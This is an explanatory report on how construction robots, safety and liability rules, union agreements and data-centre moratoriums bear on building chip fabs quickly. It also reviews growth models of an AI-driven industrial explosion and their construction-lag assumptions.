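To decide whether robots would let it hire fewer pipefitters, a fab builder would need a trial on a working site, with other trades present, lasting at least several weeks. A 96% success rate at sorting brackets, or even 100% in a simulation, would not be enough evidence. In the trial, the robots would measure, cut, carry, hang, align and join the pipe, including where a support was 20 millimeters away from its position in the design model. The contractor would publish every failure and count all the human labor, including setup, remote help and repairs.

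The trial would also need enough joints to show that the failure rate is low. If 300 joints in a row passed inspection, the builder could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of making that many good joints without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 joints, all passing. The joints should vary in size and position, since success on 3,000 copies of one easy joint would be little evidence that the robot could make the others in the ceiling.

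When pulling cable, the robots should handle runs of different lengths with several bends, keep the tension below the manufacturer's limit and connect both ends. An electrician would then check for damaged insulation and wrong connections, as they would with a human crew's work.

The contractor should also have an experienced crew do the same work on a matching floor, and record when each floor passes its pressure and electrical tests. Robots that took twice as long per joint could still finish first by working nights. If they needed far fewer people and left no more faults than the crew, they would be ready to relieve the shortage of pipefitters and electricians. To shorten the build as well, they would have to hand over the finished floor sooner, and the next trade would have to be ready to start then.

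## Safety rules, liability and labor agreements

A robot that passed such a trial would still have to work near people, under contracts written for human crews, and on a site where the owner has permission to build. Some rules slow down the robots, and others slow down construction whether people or robots do the work.

### Robots near people

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. Contractors must follow its general construction rules on training, inspections and machine guards. They must also obey the "general duty clause" of the 1970 law behind those rules, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. To enforce the clause, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it could kill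 or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible fix existed. On a shared site, OSHA can cite several firms for one hazard, including the general contractor.

An American contractor therefore needs no federal approval to bring in a drilling robot. But after an accident, OSHA can use voluntary industry standards as evidence that the hazard was well known.

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot arm and the other covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and stopping devices. It suits a factory, where an engineer assesses the risks of one layout, which then stays the same. The standard also applies to an arm on a moving base, but standards for industrial mobile robots and driverless trucks cover the base's travel. Those are written for prepared floors and trained staff. Driverless earthmoving machines have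 their own standard, ISO 17757. None of these standards fits a ceiling-drilling robot well when it works on an unfinished floor with open edges and workers from several other firms walking past.

A robot can share space with people if it stops before anyone reaches it. The required distance is roughly

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + d + c,

where vₕ is a person's walking speed, vᵣ is the robot's speed, tᵣ is its reaction time, tₛ and d are the time and distance it needs to brake, and c is a safety margin. Take a walking speed of 1.6 meters a second, an arm moving at 1 meter a second, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking that takes 0.5 seconds and 0.25 meters, and a margin of 0.4 meters. S is then about 2.2 meters, so the arm has to stop whenever someone walks past in an ordinary corridor. If that happens 20 times an hour and costs 30 seconds each time, the robot loses a sixth of its working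 time. Slowing the arm to a quarter of its speed cuts the distance to about 1.2 meters, but then the work takes longer.

The European Union puts more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Its new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, requires driverless mobile machines either to work inside a protected zone or to detect people and obstacles. Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess any machine whose safety functions depend on "self-evolving" machine learning. A pipefitting robot with learned skills could avoid that assessment if a conventional laser scanner triggered its safety stops. It is arguable whether "self-evolving" covers models that stop learning before they go on sale.

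Japan, whose government promotes site robots, relies more on keeping people away. In 2024 its infrastructure ministry launched i-Construction 2.0, a program that aims to cut the labor needed on sites by 30% by fiscal 2040. The ministry's safety rules for automated earthmoving set aside zones that people normally may not enter, much as Kajima did at its dam. Japanese law traditionally required a fence around robot arms with motors above 80 watts, but since 2013 employers have been able to do without one if a risk assessment shows that it is safe. Zones work for a dam but would be hard to maintain in a fab ceiling where four trades need to work in the same stretch.

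### Drones beyond the operator's sight

American drone pilots still have to keep their aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and it faced a legal deadline of December 7, 2026, to finish it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on December 3.

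The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some airspace. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to make infrastructure inspection much easier. It would help less on a factory site, because a square site of 130 acres is only about 725 meters across, and a pilot in the middle can usually see the drone anyway. The gain there would be letting one person in an office fly drones over many sites.

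### Who pays when the drill hits a cable

Some concrete floors contain steel cables, called tendons, that crews pull tight after the concrete hardens. The pull on a common half-inch tendon is about 33,000 pounds. If a robot drills where the model shows no tendon but cuts one, the tendon can burst out of the concrete, and engineers have to check whether the floor is still strong enough.

Say the repair costs $60,000, idle crews cost $20,000, and the owner loses $420,000 because the plant opens late. The robot's log shows that it drilled within 3 millimeters of the planned position.

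| Party | Why it might pay | Its best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The model showed the tendon in the wrong place | The concrete crew moved the tendon, or the model was for information only |
| General contractor | It coordinated the trades and released the drilling file | It relied on the owner's design |
| Drilling subcontractor, which operates the robot | It did not scan the floor before drilling | Its contract did not require a scan |
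| Robot maker | It advertised a cable detector that failed | The robot drilled where the file told it to |

Under the Supreme Court's *Spearin* decision of 1918, an owner who supplies the plans implicitly promises that they are good enough to build from, which helps the contractor if the plans were wrong. But the standard general conditions of the American Institute of Architects (AIA) make the contractor responsible for its methods, and drilling without a scan is a choice of method. The 2017 edition of those conditions has no clause on robots.

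Liability may depend on whether the model is a contract document. In 2022 the AIA published separate contract exhibits for projects where the model can be one and for projects where it cannot. If it is not, a contractor who feeds it straight to a robot takes much of the risk. The robot has no way to detect a discrepancy that people drilling from the official drawings might have noticed.

Under the AIA conditions, the owner and contractor also waive claims against each other for indirect losses such as lost profits, so the owner absorbs the $420,000, which is most of the damage, and the others argue over $80,000. The robot maker probably pays nothing. If the robot had malfunctioned, the maker's liability would likely still be limited, because suppliers commonly cap it at around the price of the machine or the rental fees.

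Insurance may cover only part of the loss. A builder's risk policy, which covers a project under construction, might pay for the physical repair, but with a $50,000 deductible it would pay only $10,000. It covers delay only if someone bought delay coverage. The subcontractor's general liability policy may exclude damage to the part of the building it was working on, and the designer's professional policy pays only if the designer was negligent.

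If the tendon injures a worker, workers' compensation pays regardless of fault and usually prevents the worker from suing the employer. The worker can still sue the robot maker. In the European Union, a new product liability law treats software as a product from December 9, 2026, but it does not cover damage to property used only for business, so it would not cover the damage to the floor.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions to their policies for losses that arise from generative AI. These exclusions probably would not apply to a robot that follows a list of coordinates, but they might apply to one that chooses its own movements with a large language model. Contractors will need to check whether their policies exclude such losses before they lease general-purpose robots.

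Scanning the floor with radar first would avoid most of these arguments. But at two minutes a hole, scanning for 9,000 holes would take 300 hours, about as long as drilling them with one robot.

### Which trade runs the robot

Unionized American sites divide work by craft jurisdiction, the understanding that certain tasks belong to certain trades. For example, carpenters lay out walls and pipefitters lay out their own pipes. If a robot prints the layout for four trades in one pass, the union for each trade can claim that work.

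If a union threatens to strike over such an assignment, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for private-sector labor relations, can decide who gets the work. It considers existing contracts, skills, past practice, efficiency and the employer's preference. The unions can also settle the dispute by having each trade send a worker, which could be expensive. On the medical building in Los Angeles, three more workers beside the robot for all 79 days would have added 1,896 hours of labor, more than the roughly 1,700 hours the robot saved.

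Many large projects deal with such disputes in advance through a project labor agreement, which the owner or main contractor signs with the building trades unions before hiring starts. The agreement sets terms for the whole job, normally bans strikes and lockouts, and provides a quick way to settle which trade does which work. It could also specify who will operate each robot before the robot arrives.

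Contractors who skip that step may have to bargain later. *Is That Robot in the Bargaining Unit?*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, says a company may have to bargain when it changes only how work gets done or who does it. The firm adds that a union can picket or request extensive information even when the company has no duty to bargain.

### The doors that carpenters refused to hang

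Unions can also negotiate work-preservation clauses, which keep tasks for the workers who have traditionally done them. The leading case, *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967), involved a housing project in Philadelphia that needed 3,600 doors. Carpenters there normally received blank doors, trimmed them to fit and cut the recesses for locks and hinges. The contractor, Frouge, ordered doors with that work already done. The carpenters refused the doors, as their agreement allowed, so Frouge sent them back and bought blank ones.

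The door manufacturers argued that this was an illegal boycott of their product. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the carpenters were trying to keep work they already did for their own employer, which the law allows, rather than put pressure on another company. The Court did not decide whether a union could use a boycott to win work its members had never done.

The Court limited this protection in 1977. Steamfitters in New York, whose agreement reserved pipe cutting for them, had refused to install heating and cooling units with factory-fitted pipes. The Court ruled against them because the general contractor had specified the units and the steamfitters' employer had no power to change the choice. By the same logic, a chip-plant owner who specifies prefabricated pipe racks in the main contract is in a stronger position than a subcontractor who chooses them on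 its own.

These cases matter more for prefabrication than for robots on site, because a union that wants to keep on-site work can often ask for its members to run the robot. Elevator installers have long negotiated in this much detail. IUEC's *2018 Schindler 5500 MRL Settlement Agreement* (2018) settled a dispute between their union and the manufacturer Schindler over the manufacture, assembly and installation of a single elevator model. Another agreement, between the Elevator Contractors of America and IUEC, provides for a work preservation fund.

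Few public construction agreements mention robots. The clearest recent restriction on automation is in the contract that East and Gulf Coast longshoremen ratified in February 2025. It bars fully automated equipment until 2030 and ties some partial automation to new jobs. Crane operators or ironworkers could ask for similar terms if robots began to take over most of their work.

So far, several construction unions have chosen to train their members instead:

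- The Northern California carpenters' training center began teaching members to run Dusty's layout robot in 2022, with a trainer who did not work for Dusty, according to Lau (2022), in *Carpenters Union Launches Dusty Training Course*. ENR's *Embracing Robots in the Construction Workflow* lists drone piloting among the center's other courses.
- The Operating Engineers, who run heavy equipment, signed a multi-year deal to train members on autonomous machines. Crowe contrasts this with the Teamsters, who helped persuade the Senate to leave driverless trucks out of a 2017 bill.
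- Painters' union locals in San Francisco used a robot from Raise Robotics, a local startup, to mark out a facade on a city utility building. They first took a two-day class, according to Organized Labor's *What AI Gets Wrong*.

Conley Oster, a cofounder of Raise, told the paper that his company would get no big projects if the unions did not want it there. Unions therefore have bargaining power over robots in cities like San Francisco, but much less where most contractors are nonunion.

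### Too few workers, or too few jobs

Robots meet less resistance when contractors cannot fill vacancies. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated in January 2026 that the industry would need 349,000 more workers that year and 456,000 in 2027, according to Dusty Robotics' *Data Center Construction Labor Shortage*. The first figure is about 4% of American construction employment. Dusty also cites an August 2025 survey of 1,342 firms, in which 79% of those that employ mechanics found the positions hard to fill and 45% of firms blamed delays on a lack of workers.

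These numbers come from employers, and Dusty sells robots that save labor. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) reports a similar warning from Kelly Services, a staffing company that makes money by filling jobs. TSMC's trouble finding tool installers in Arizona is better evidence, because it delayed a plant that the company badly wanted to open. Even that led to a dispute in 2023, when TSMC tried to bring in specialists from Taiwan and the local pipefitters' union asked Congress to block their visas. The company and the building trades did not settle until that December.

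Suppose a plant needs 6,000 workers and the contractor can find only 4,500. Robots that do a quarter of the work would fill the gap without displacing anyone. In a slump, when 6,000 workers are available, the same robots would displace 1,500 of them. Unions therefore have good reason to accept robots now and still ask for guarantees that would hold in a downturn.

Rich Harlan, who trains pipefitters in San Francisco, told Organized Labor that software people may accept a result that is 80% right, but customers will not accept pipes that leak 20% of the time. His doubt about robots seems justified for current models, but might not be if the pipes they install start passing pressure tests.

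Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that building trades unions advocate for data centers for the jobs, while members of other unions fear that AI will eventually take theirs.

### Data center moratoriums

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits to data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes studying how large data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date.

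The headline of ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) overstates the state's order. The order spares projects that need only local approvals and those whose state applications were already complete. It also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. One of these, a university supercomputing center near Buffalo, broke ground in November (Obando, 2026, *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*). The order does not stop chip plants such as Micron's, because they are not data centers.

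The legislature wants to go further, with a bill that would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

Texas has more at stake, because far more developers want to build there. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting for a grid connection. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that Texas had received requests for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centers. The audit delays about 300 projects until at least mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Developers must show that they control their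 sites, have ordered equipment and put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt campus.

Some of this delay is less severe than it sounds. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the grid operator had already planned a similar check, and regulators have let it keep processing applications during the audit. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that many other projects fall outside the order. The audit may even help serious developers by removing speculative requests from the queue.

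Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced restrictions, but most restrictions in force are local, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

The Texas pause, from early August to mid-December, is slightly longer than the 122 days xAI took to turn an old factory into Colossus. New York's pause could last three times as long.

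### Which rules a government could lift quickly

| Rule | What it slows | Quickest way to lift it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping drones in sight | Robots | The FAA grants a waiver | More risk of collisions |
| General duty to protect workers | Robots, slightly | The labor secretary grants a defense exemption | More injuries |
| Work-preservation clauses | Robots and prefabrication | The employer and union renegotiate | Pay or job guarantees |
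| New York's moratorium | Buildings | The governor withdraws the order | Residents lose the study and their say |
| Grid studies | Buildings | Regulators connect projects sooner | Blackouts or higher bills |
| Pressure tests and inspections | Buildings | An emergency order | Leaks, fires and hidden defects |

The United States has so few rules on robots that lifting them would gain little. The workplace safety law already lets the labor secretary grant exemptions to protect national defense, although workers must get notice and a chance for a hearing if an exemption lasts more than six months. But a contractor doesn't need an exemption to put a robot on site. Liability, insurance and union agreements probably limit the use of robots more than OSHA's rules do, and the government cannot cancel them with a single order. It could offer to cover unusual losses, as it does for nuclear accidents.

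Relaxing safety rules for robots could sometimes make construction both faster and safer. In the United States, 1,075 construction workers died on the job in 2023, and falls, slips and trips caused about 39% of those deaths. A ceiling-drilling robot that keeps people off ladders may save lives even if it occasionally hurts someone. The case for relaxing the rules is weaker for a driverless excavator working near a crowded foundation.

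Removing a 12-month wait for permission to build would save far more time than fully automating earthwork. Governments have removed such waits before, for wartime plants and some recent chip projects.

The burden falls mainly on the neighbors. In a June 2026 poll, 56% of Texans opposed data centers in their own communities. State leaders had been trying to attract the industry only months before the audit, so a government that overrides local objections may have to stop projects later, after developers have spent more money.

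Waiving a grid study also does not supply any electricity. In Memphis, xAI generated its own with gas turbines, but people nearby breathed the exhaust before regulators had decided whether to allow it.

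## Growth models in which robots build the factories

The main models of an industrial explosion mostly leave out permits and moratoriums. They calculate how quickly machines could make enough new machines and buildings to double the size of industry, and how much the time spent on construction would slow that doubling.

### A tenfold gain before robots take over

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin before robots can do most physical work, though they describe the paper as a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear phones or other sensors. The AI watches what they do, advises each of them in real time and adjusts the plan for the whole project.

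| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People who lose office jobs to AI switch to manual work |

Multiplying the three gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

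Some of this is probably double counting, since top firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. The threefold gain from better organization also looks high. Binder's own later calculation uses data in which a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could copy, such as good management. Copying them would raise output by a factor of about 1.15 instead of 3, which would reduce the total from 12 to 4.6. The two comparisons may not measure productivity in the same way, but they differ enough to make the tenfold figure very uncertain.

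Workers also need machines. A factory that already runs 16 hours a day can add only 50% to its machine hours by running all night, so producing ten times as much would require new plants or far more output from each machine. A tenfold rise in output across the economy also does not mean that crews finish a building ten times faster, because extra workers would crowd the site.

### Two routes to a one-year doubling

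Once robots can replace human workers entirely, labor no longer limits growth in the number of robots and other machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One estimate starts from 2022, when American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used. If all of that value were new capital, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce as much capital as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. They treat construction time as a small correction, because very ambitious builders can finish a factory in under a year.

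The 2.1 years is a payback time, and new machines could start producing before it ends. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be 0.693 × 2.1 years, or about 17 months, even without better management. Wear and tear would lengthen it, as would the need to expand the mines, power plants and buildings that manufacturers rely on but do not own.

Their other estimate is based on what a robot could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night would work three times as many hours, and good AI control might double its output per hour, so it would earn about $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

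Robots could not double that fast, because new robot factories would have to go up in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. Today's robot prices also spread a factory's cost over many years of production, and with such rapid growth manufacturers would have to recover that cost much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems fade once the doubling time reaches about two years. They estimate a doubling time of one to two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

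Construction time therefore matters much more to the robot estimate than to the factory estimate. The note's main text gives an initial doubling time of one year, but its appendix ends by putting it at "a few years, rather than months or decades."

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which factories take two years to copy themselves. If three-quarters of them make more factories, their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. The same paper calculates that a robot could pay for itself in less than six months, so doubling takes about five times as long when the time to build factories is included.

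### Binder's input-output tables

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first post in a series, Binder uses American government data on 398 industries instead of these shortcuts. The tables record what each industry buys from every other. Binder adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs, how fast they wear out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. The fastest steady growth rate is the largest g for which

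x = Ax + Dx + gBx

has a solution. Here x is the list of every industry's output, A gives the materials and services each unit of output uses up, D gives the capital it wears out, and B gives the capital it needs. Everything the economy makes goes into supplies, replacements or expansion.

With a single industry, the calculation is short. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of machinery and needs 50 cents of plant. That leaves 40 cents for new plant, so g = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 a year, and the industry doubles in 10.4 months. The real tables give similar rates, depending on how hard the plants run:

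| Use of existing plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity on existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency: around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

These rates assume that a robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the emergency rate falls to 0.46, at which the economy still doubles in a year and a half. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would also slow growth, to a rate of 0.45.

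The growth rates describe an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. Construction would account for 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% now, and machinery for 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Binder estimates that during the transition to such an economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. The rates also assume that people consume none of the output. If they consumed half of it, the economy would double every 20 months.

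### How construction lags slow growth

A half-built factory ties up steel, machines and robot time without producing anything. The effect on growth follows from a short equation. Let K(t) be the capital in use at time t, r the growth rate if new capital worked immediately, and L the construction lag, the average time capital is tied up before it produces. The capital that comes into use today was paid for by the smaller economy of L years ago, so

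dK/dt = r × K(t − L).

If capital grows steadily at rate g, then K(t) is proportional to e^(gt), and K(t − L) is smaller than K(t) by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting this and canceling K(t) from both sides leaves

g = r × e^(−gL).

Because g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess and correct. With r = 0.8 and L = 1 year, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.8 × e^(−0.5) = 0.485. Putting 0.485 back in gives 0.493, and the answer soon settles at 0.49.

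If builders spend evenly over the job, the average lag between spending and completion is half the build time, because the foundations are paid for at the start of the project and the last machine is paid for just before the end.

| Lag (L) | Build time | Doubling time if r = 0.8 | Doubling time if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.25 years | 6 months | 12.3 months | 7.0 months |
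| 0.5 years | 1 year | 14.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 17.0 months | 11.0 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 22.1 months | 15.4 months |

Building four times as fast, in six months instead of two years, shortens the doubling time from 17 months to about 12. That is a large gain, but the growth rate rises by only about 40%. Long lags also reduce the value of other improvements. With a two-year lag, doubling r raises the growth rate g only from 0.38 to 0.54. Davidson and Hadshar assume that growth doubles when robots become twice as easy to make, which is exactly true only if the lag L is zero.

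The equation applies one lag to all capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives structures and equipment separate lags, which makes construction speed matter even less. With an equipment lag of about five weeks, robots that cut construction time from two years to six months would raise the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.70 per year and shorten the doubling time by only about two months, from 14 months to 12.

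With a six-month lag for structures and the same five weeks for equipment, the post gives a growth rate of 0.66. Later in the series, Binder quotes 0.63 for this case and gets 0.68 with a separate lag for each industry. At all three rates, the economy doubles in 12 to 13 months.

Binder then asks how much faster the economy could grow if producers changed their methods without inventing anything new. An automated company needs no offices, payroll department or driver's cabs, and it can copy the best plants in its industry. It can also use cheaper machines and buildings that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Older methods become attractive too, because robots would make labor cheap. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less capital per ton.

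Together these changes raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. The gain from removing offices and other things only people need is the best supported, but it raises the rate only to 0.88. The gain from shorter-lived capital is much less certain. About half of it comes from buildings, and the AI model Claude estimated how cheaply each kind of building or machine could be made, without measurements to support the estimates.

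### What the short lags assume

*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night, with AI handling the logistics, could plausibly finish industrial structures in three to six months. It puts current best practice at about six months, based on Tesla's 168 working days in Shanghai, but 168 working days is about eight calendar months.

Binder's industry-by-industry version removes all permitting time and uses the fastest demonstrated time for each physical step, with heavy prefabrication. It keeps some waits, such as the time concrete needs to harden, but leaves out queues for equipment. For example, it counts a power transformer as three months of manufacturing, although a buyer today may wait years for one.

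Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily for some time, because its transformer factories would have grown along with everything else. It is much less reasonable for the first few years, when every builder would want transformers at once.

Five weeks is also a short lag for fab equipment. Installing and commissioning the tools takes about nine months in Micron's draft timetable and took TSMC about two years in Arizona. Tools make up most of a fab's cost, so much of the money would be tied up during installation. With a six-month lag for all equipment and a two-year lag for structures, Binder's table gives a growth rate of 0.54, or a doubling time of about 15 months. Long installation times would therefore slow growth noticeably but not change the basic result.

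These calculations take a short lag as an input, so they show what fast construction would make possible but not whether robots can build that fast. Vasco Grilo made a broader version of this point when sharing an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

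Detailed engineering studies would help. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people rarely work out how long AI with given abilities would need to develop a particular technology. It identifies only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could double within weeks. A similar study of a fab would have to estimate how long robots would need for each stage, including the pipework.

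### Delays and the last human tasks

Binder argues that slow adoption of AI would postpone an industrial explosion without preventing it. The lag equation supports a similar conclusion about construction. Longer build times slow growth but don't stop it, because g stays above zero however large L is.

Binder has a related answer to the objection that robots may be unable to do some jobs. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers robots replace in the other 19 can move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before running short of people, and Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then. Growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 doublings, or about four and a half years at Binder's pace. If people had to do one task in three, production would reach the limit after growing threefold, in less than two years.

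This argument assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. An accountant would need more than a week of training to become a pipefitter, although AI coaching might shorten the training. Kajima needed only about three months to train site managers to run its welding robots.

If the remaining human tasks are on the critical path, they could also keep build times long even with plenty of workers. This would slow growth from the start rather than after 20-fold expansion. But judging by the lag table, it would add only months to each doubling.

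### How many robots factories could make by 2030

Before robots can build factories, someone has to build the factories that make robots. In April 2026, Epoch AI studied this earlier period. It assumed that robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to soar, but that human managers and workers still run the expansion. It mostly set aside robots building robots, which would speed up growth after the early waves of production.

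With money no object, Epoch thinks a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China, compared with two years or more in the West. To estimate how fast production could grow once demand soared, Epoch looked at earlier emergencies:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, World War II | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
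| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | about 1 | 4.65 times |
| Small military drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times |

In the cases Epoch considers most comparable, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise would let the output of established types of robot, such as industrial arms, double every 10 to 16 months. That is close to Binder's doubling time for the whole economy, even though human workers would still be running the factories. But these cases would be hard to repeat in peacetime, because wartime governments could take over car plants and direct materials to them.

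Most robot parts are plentiful, but precision gearboxes are not. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them to turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about three million planetary gearboxes a year, the type robots use in joints that carry heavy loads. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025.

Robots with the very dexterous hands needed for jobs like pipefitting could require three times as many gearboxes. A wheeled robot with two arms would need fewer because it has no leg joints. Epoch also expects gearbox makers to expand, and they could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a surge in demand.

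If demand soared at the end of 2027, much of 2028 would go into building factories. Epoch thinks annual humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Even the low end, 1.5 million robots, is a lot for construction. A large fab needs an average of about 6,000 workers, so if one robot replaced one worker, 1.5 million could staff 250 such projects. Most of the robots would go to other industries, but builders would probably soon be limited more by what the robots could do than by how many they could get.

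### If physical work stays hard to automate

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) considers what happens if robots remain far behind AI that works on computers. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people do easily, such as walking and handling objects, are harder for machines than mathematics. The economist Pascual Restrepo had modeled an economy in which AI can do any essential job given enough computing power. In Bara's version, physical tasks require ten million times as much computing power as mental ones, or in some cases cannot be automated.

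In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by 22% a year. AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

The 92 years probably comes from a mix-up of units. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, then uses 10²² operations per year in the example. A year has about 32 million seconds. If the capacity is converted to operations per year and everything else stays the same, robots could take over the physical work in about six years. But the example covers only 500,000 workers, and replacing a thousand times as many would take a thousand times the computing power, adding about 35 years at the same growth rate, so neither estimate is a useful forecast.

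If robots can never do some essential physical tasks, production depends on how many people are available to do them. In one version of Bara's model, where such tasks account for half of production and the number of workers stays fixed, output grows half as fast as computing power. Even this may be too optimistic for construction, because the formula assumes that more thinking can make up for less physical work. A plant can't produce anything until its pipework is finished, however good the drawings are.

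### The dispute over chip production

Computer chips control the robots, so a shortage of fabs could hold back everything else. A commenter on Binder's first post expected leading-edge chip production to be the main obstacle and thought doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, answered that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy would need, and that chipmakers could compensate for long lead times by expanding production. The post describes how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, not how fast today's economy could reach that mix. Binder also acknowledged not having studied chips in detail and said the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

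The reader doubted that more spending could scale up such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings. Another reader asked whether the problem applied to all chips or only the most advanced ones. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Older kinds of chip should be easier to make in large numbers.

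Chips can still be a serious problem even though they are a small share of the cost, because a robot is useless without a controller. Binder suggests expanding chip capacity in advance, which could work but would take an enormous amount of construction. If chip capacity doubled every year and a fab took 38 months from permitting to production, as Exyte says it does in the United States, builders would need about eight fabs in progress for every one in operation. At Taiwan's 20 months, they would need about two. Faster construction may therefore matter more for chips than the growth rates for the whole economy suggest.

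Fabs also need skilled engineers and technicians. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of these workers will limit how much AI computing power chipmakers can add by 2034, though a significant expansion still seems plausible. AI that could do the engineers' work and robots that could do the technicians' work would ease that limit.

Neither would remove the need to test real chips. A new fab has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, and *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even perfect analysis needs data from production. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through a fab, so engineers who wait for finished chips before making the next change get about four rounds of learning a year. They can test many changes in each round and inspect wafers along the way. They also have less to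 learn if they copy a working fab. Binder assumes that AI could shorten the 90 days to about 30, which would allow 12 rounds a year.
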